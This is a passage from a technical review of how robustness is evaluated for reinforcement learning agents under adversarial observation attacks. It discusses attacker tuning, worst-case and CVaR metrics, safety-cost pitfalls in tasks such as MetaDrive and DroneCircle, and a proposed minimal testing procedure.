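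where the right-hand sides cover every attacker within the budget. A test therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case return and a lower bound on the worst-case cost. An agent that keeps a return of 4,000 under the worst of 30 attacks might still drop to −500 under the 31st.

Chance, by contrast, tends to make the score too low, because a tester estimates the return under each attack from a limited number of episodes and then takes the lowest of these noisy estimates. Suppose 2,328 attackers are equally strong and returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 1,000. The lowest average will typically be about 490 below the true value with 50 episodes per attacker, and about 110 below with 1,000. Running the worst attacker again on fresh episodes removes this error, but no similar check corrects for attacks that nobody tried.

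### How many attackers a test needs

The standard attacks on reward in 2026 are Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD. All three need training, so their strength depends on settings such as the learning rate. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tried 776 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, for a total of 2,328 attackers per victim. Earlier papers had used 30, 50 or 216.

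They also tested whether attack settings found for one defence could be reused against others. They trained agents with six different defences, attacked each with PA-AD under 432 combinations of settings, and listed the strongest 5% for each defence. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of entries two lists share divided by the number of distinct entries across both. The similarities were low, so settings that break one defence often fail against another. A new defence can therefore look strong only because the tester reused settings that had worked on an old one.

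This matters more on some tasks than others. In a smaller test, Andam and colleagues ran 432 Robust Sarsa attackers against agents trained with the A3C algorithm and the state-adversarial penalty. On Walker2d, the strongest attacker cut the return to 714, while the strongest 5% cut it to 993 on average. On Hopper, the figures were 992 and 999, so almost any well-tuned attacker would have had nearly the same effect.

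The choice of attack can matter more than its settings. One group of Walker2d agents, trained against a PA-AD-type attacker, had a return of 5,781 without an attack. Their return fell to 4,701 under the strongest SA-RL attacker, 3,737 under the strongest PA-AD attacker and 1,624 under Robust Sarsa. A tester who ran only SA-RL would have reported nearly three times the return that the agents earned under Robust Sarsa.

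Tests on this scale take a lot of computing time. In their other 2026 paper, Andam and colleagues put the total for all 2,328 attackers at 1,382 CPU-hours for one training method in one environment, or about 33,000 CPU-hours for the eight methods and three environments they compared. Each agent took two to three hours to train.

Random search over the settings takes less compute than trying every combination. If 5% of all combinations produce a strong attacker, 7 random tries have a 30% chance of finding one, and 56 tries have a 94% chance. When Andam and colleagues tried this with Robust Sarsa, random searches of 7 to 56 combinations never beat the full grid, but the larger ones came close.

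Their procedure has a weakness that adding more attackers would not fix. For each training method, they ran the full set of attackers on several candidate agents and reported the agent that did best, so they used the same attackers to choose the agents and to produce the final scores. New attackers would probably do somewhat more damage than these scores suggest. The fairest comparison would hold back some attackers until the agents had been chosen.

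### Averages that hide failures

An agent's performance against the worst attacker matters more than its average performance, because a real attacker can tune the attack too. Andam and colleagues compared five agents under 432 PA-AD attackers. The agent with the best mean and median results failed catastrophically under a few of them, while a lower-ranked agent never failed badly.

They recommend the minimum, or the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the results of the strongest few per cent of attackers. The choice between them can change how training methods rank. On Walker2d, their own method, Advis, beat the state-adversarial penalty when they averaged over the strongest 2% of attackers or fewer, but lost when they included more.

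A drawback of using CVaR for testing is that it depends on which attackers the tester includes. Adding 2,000 useless attackers would double the number in the strongest 1%. That group would then include milder attackers, which would make the agent look better even though the minimum stayed the same.

Averaging over episodes can also hide failures. Both of Andam and colleagues' papers summarise each attack by the interquartile mean, which makes scores steadier by discarding the best and worst quarters of episodes. But if an attack made a robot fall in 200 of 1,000 episodes and did nothing in the rest, all 200 falls would be in the discarded worst quarter and the score would barely change. The interquartile mean is therefore unsuitable for measuring safety, where a fall in one episode out of five is a serious failure. It also doesn't strictly give the upper bound on expected return, because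 that bound applies to the ordinary mean.

### What the libraries measure

Researchers used to build their attack code on earlier researchers' code, and errors spread. For example, the original program for the state-adversarial penalty searches for false observations, and the search needs random noise to leave its starting point. The program added too little noise, especially early in training, when the budget is small. According to Andam and colleagues, most later programs inherited the mistake.

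They rewrote six defences and the main attacks, including MAD and the critic attack, as separate programs in their library, advrl. It saves the settings, the random seeds and the reward of every episode, so others can check a result. It doesn't save safety costs, and neither of their papers reports any. All 2,328 attackers were trained to cut reward, so such a test could miss safety failures. In the experiments on the ANYmal robot, a reward-cutting attacker never caused a fall, but another attacker with the same limits did.

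*RoAd-RL* covers simpler attacks: FGSM, PGD, and a method that changes only the two most influential features at each step. It combines them with seven defences that clean up observations before the policy reads them. The *RoAd-RL* package does include safety measures, such as the share of episodes that end early. But the published benchmark of 192 combinations reports only return, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.05 and divided by the return without an attack:

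$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{0.05 \, R(0)} \int_0^{0.05} R(\varepsilon) \, d\varepsilon$$

A score of 1 means the attacks did no damage on average, but an average can hide a collapse in reward at larger budgets. If an agent earns 100 at every tested budget up to 0.025 and nothing at 0.05, connecting the points with straight lines gives a score of 0.75.

The benchmark also shows why a tester should first check that the agent performs well without attacks. A PPO agent for LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, scored 1.28 to 1.47 under attack, as if the attacks had helped it. In training it had reached a return of only 122.5, compared with 273.4 for a DQN agent. The paper explains that the agent was already weak and small disturbances sometimes improved it. Dividing by a low normal return also exaggerates every change.

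Another PPO agent, which drove a simulated car on a motorway, scored exactly 1.000 under all three attacks with every defence. A policy that ignores its observations would produce the same result. The paper describes this environment as largely robust, but a tester should first check whether the agent's actions depend on its observations.

Defences need the same check. One that clips unusual readings lowered the LunarLander DQN agent's score under FGSM from 0.79 to −0.45, so it did far more harm than the attack. Another, which averages the last three observations, raised a SAC agent's score under PGD from 0.59 to 0.75.

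However, the attacks in this benchmark compute their gradients through the policy alone, and the defence then processes the result. An attacker who knew about the averaging could add the same error for three steps in a row, and averaging would not reduce it. The benchmark therefore measures protection only against attackers who don't know about the defence.

IRT SystemX's *Adaro-RL* is another library of attacks, with scripts for training, attacking and retraining agents. A common library makes results easier to reproduce, but repeating a test that records only return will miss the same safety failures.

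### Return, cost and episodes that end early

The clearest example of an attack reducing safety with little change in return comes from the driving simulator MetaDrive. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, the car's average return was 256.5 without an attack and 254.7, 255.8 and 246.7 at three increasing attack budgets. Its average safety cost rose from 0.01 to 11.93.

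Cost isn't a complete measure of safety either, because in this task it counts only speeding. Collisions and leaving the road end the episode but add no cost, so a car that crashed without ever speeding would have a cost of zero.

The drone in the same paper's DroneCircle task shows a further problem. Its cost counts the steps it spends outside a boundary, so the total for an episode is

$$\text{episode cost} = \text{cost per step} \times \text{number of steps}$$

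At an attack budget of 0.01, the drone's cost per step was 0.092, and 4% of episodes ended early. The average total cost was 27.2, which corresponds to about 295 of the 300 possible steps. At a budget of 0.20, the cost per step was 0.264, nearly three times as high, and 94% of episodes ended early. An episode that ended after 100 steps at that rate would have a total cost of 26.4, slightly less than the average under the weakest attack.

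The total fell from 54.8 at an attack budget of 0.05 to 43.2 at 0.10, so someone who compared only these totals would conclude that the drone was safer under the stronger attack. The paper's main chart stops at 0.05 for this task because the total stops rising there. The text explains this, but a reader who looks only at the chart won't see the budgets at which nearly every flight ended early.

The true worst-case total can't fall as the budget grows, so it must be at least 54.8 at a budget of 0.20. The measured totals are lower, so the attack wasn't maximising this quantity. An attack that did would keep the drone in the air and outside the boundary for as long as possible. Few operators would prefer the attack that ends the flight, so the measure is flawed.

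The cost per step solves part of the problem. The paper pools all episodes, dividing their total cost by their total number of steps:

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i T_i}$$

where C_i is the cost of episode *i* and T_i its length. Pooling gives long episodes more weight. Suppose one episode lasts 300 steps without a violation, and another ends after 10 steps that are all violations. The pooled rate is 10/310, or 3%, although the average of the two episodes' rates is 50%. A robot that obeys every limit until it suddenly crashes has a rate of zero by either method.

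Another remedy is to count every remaining step as a violation when an episode ends early, as in the trial with the small wheeled robot. Leaving the track then can't reduce the recorded violations, but the total no longer separates speeding from steps the robot never drove.

Evaluators who report the share of episodes that end early should also report why they ended. An episode may end because a robot fell, reached its goal or ran out of time. In the attacks on the Autoware driving software, for example, most failures were delays rather than collisions.

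None of these measures shows how serious a violation was. Recording the smallest safety margin h in each episode would, and it needs no extra runs.

### The smallest budget that causes failure

A tester can look for the smallest budget at which some attack pushes the average cost above its limit κ, instead of fixing the budget and measuring the damage. This number is easy to compare with known sensor errors. If a speed sensor is accurate to 0.1 metres per second and the agent first fails at 0.05, ordinary sensor errors may be large enough to make it fail.

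The smallest budget at which an attack succeeds can overstate the agent's robustness, because a better attack might succeed with less. A certificate can understate it, because the agent may also withstand budgets larger than the certificate covers. If a certificate covers budgets up to 0.01 and an attack succeeds at 0.06, the true threshold lies between the two, provided that both use the same definition of failure. A wider gap means more uncertainty about the threshold.

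The measured threshold can depend heavily on the attack. For the slower CarRun agents, trained with the FOCOPS method, it was between 0.10 and 0.20 under the demonstration-guided attack, but Liu and colleagues' maximum-cost attack made another FOCOPS agent unsafe in the same task at 0.05.

### Choosing the budget

Most papers test at one conventional budget per task, such as 0.05 for Walker2d, which makes their results comparable. Andam and colleagues also tried larger budgets with the Robust Sarsa attack, and the table gives the Walker2d agents' returns. Radial is an older defence that trains the agent on a pessimistic estimate of PPO's objective.

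| Training method | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-adversarial penalty | 803 | 410 | 107 |
| Radial | 543 | 542 | 476 |
| Advis | 3,190 | 1,936 | 910 |

Agents with the penalty did better than Radial's agents at an attack budget of 0.05, but much worse at 0.10. Advis had the highest return throughout, but its return fell by more than 70% when the budget doubled. Testing at a single conventional budget would have missed both the reversal and the drop.

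Budgets are also hard to compare between agents. *RoAd-RL* limits the change to each coordinate separately for agents with discrete actions, but limits the length of the whole change for agents with continuous actions. Its motorway agents take 25 numbers as input, so at a budget of 0.05 the first rule allows a change of length up to 0.25, five times the second rule's limit. The SAC agent, which has continuous actions, appeared fully robust on the motorway, and its smaller effective budget may be part of the reason.

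If the attack budget is too large, failure reveals little about the policy, because no policy could have succeeded. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. An agent on open ground can recover even if an attacker hides nearly everything from it for a while, but the same interference on the bridge makes it fall off, however well it has trained. A fixed budget is therefore too weak in some places and too strong in others.

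Their attacks adjust the strength to the situation. Let Q\* be the best return that any policy could earn after taking action *a* in state *s* without an attack, Q\*_worst the best it could earn against the strongest attack, and Q\*_ξ the best it could earn against a particular attack ξ. The attack is α-reward-preserving if

$$Q^*_{\xi}(s,a) \ge Q^*_{worst}(s,a) + \alpha\big(Q^*(s,a) - Q^*_{worst}(s,a)\big)$$

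If the best return is 10 without an attack and 2 under the strongest attack, α = 0.6 permits only attacks under which a well-adapted policy could still earn at least 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8. Lower values of α permit stronger attacks.

Nobody knows these best returns for a realistic robot, so Schott and colleagues use a slowly updated copy of the agent in place of the best policy and train a critic to predict its return at each attack strength. At every step, the program checks 40 strengths, finds the largest that should preserve enough reward, and picks a random strength that is usually below it.

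The method was designed for training and tested with false observations on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot. Agents trained against a fixed attack strength did well near that strength and worse at much smaller or larger ones. Training with random strengths helped over a wider range. Agents trained with α = 0.6 earned more reward than either group at every tested strength and with no attack. Since even a carefully trained agent can be specialised to one attack strength, a test should include both weaker and stronger attacks than those used in training.

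A good score under reward-preserving attacks is weak evidence of security, because these attacks leave the task solvable and a real attacker has no reason to. For example, someone who wants a robot to fall will wait to attack until it is on a bridge.

They can still help explain a failure. If a better policy could have withstood the attack, more training may help. If no policy could have, the fix has to be something else, such as a second sensor or a route that avoids the bridge.

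The limit on lost reward is the wrong limit for safety. In the example of the car beside the cliff, the attack that sends the car along the shortcut raises its reward, so the limit wouldn't rule it out. An equivalent limit for safety would allow only attacks under which some policy could still keep the system safe. For pushes, the robust invariant set contains exactly the states from which a policy can do this.

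### A minimal test for both aims

The results suggest a test that is much smaller than 2,328 attackers per agent but covers both reward and safety:

1. Measure return, cost and early endings without an attack, with any defence switched on, and check that the agent performs its task well. Otherwise a weak agent can look robust, like the LunarLander agent whose score rose under attack, and a harmful defence can escape notice.

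2. State what the attacker can change, by how much and how fast, in physical units where possible. Then test at several budgets, including some above the training budget. The Walker2d agents changed places when the budget rose from 0.05 to 0.075.

3. Add random noise of the same size as a control. The demonstration-guided attack did less harm than noise in 3 of 15 cases. When that happens, the attack has failed, and its result is no evidence that the agent is robust.

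4. Run at least two different attacks on reward, one of which the agent has never trained against. The Walker2d agents that kept a return of 4,701 under SA-RL kept only 1,624 under Robust Sarsa.

5. Run at least two attacks on safety as well, such as the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks. Liu and colleagues' agents that had trained against the first usually exceeded their cost limit under the second. For pushes, train an attacker that gains from ending the episode in a fall, since the ANYmal robot never fell when the attacker only cut its reward.

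6. Tune every attack afresh for every agent, with a few dozen random combinations of settings if a full grid is too expensive. The strongest settings for one defence were rarely the strongest for another.

7. For each episode, record the return, the total cost, the number of steps, the smallest safety margin and the reason the episode ended. In DroneCircle, the total cost fell while violations per step and early endings both rose.

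8. Report the worst result for each measure separately, after repeating it on fresh episodes, together with the number of attackers tried. The attacker that costs the agent most reward may not be the one that makes it least safe.

Testers can save much of the compute by starting with attacks that need little of it, such as PGD on a cost critic. One repeatable violation is enough to show that an agent is unsafe within a given attack budget, so they can stop as soon as an attack succeeds. Only agents that withstand these attacks need the more compute-intensive search.
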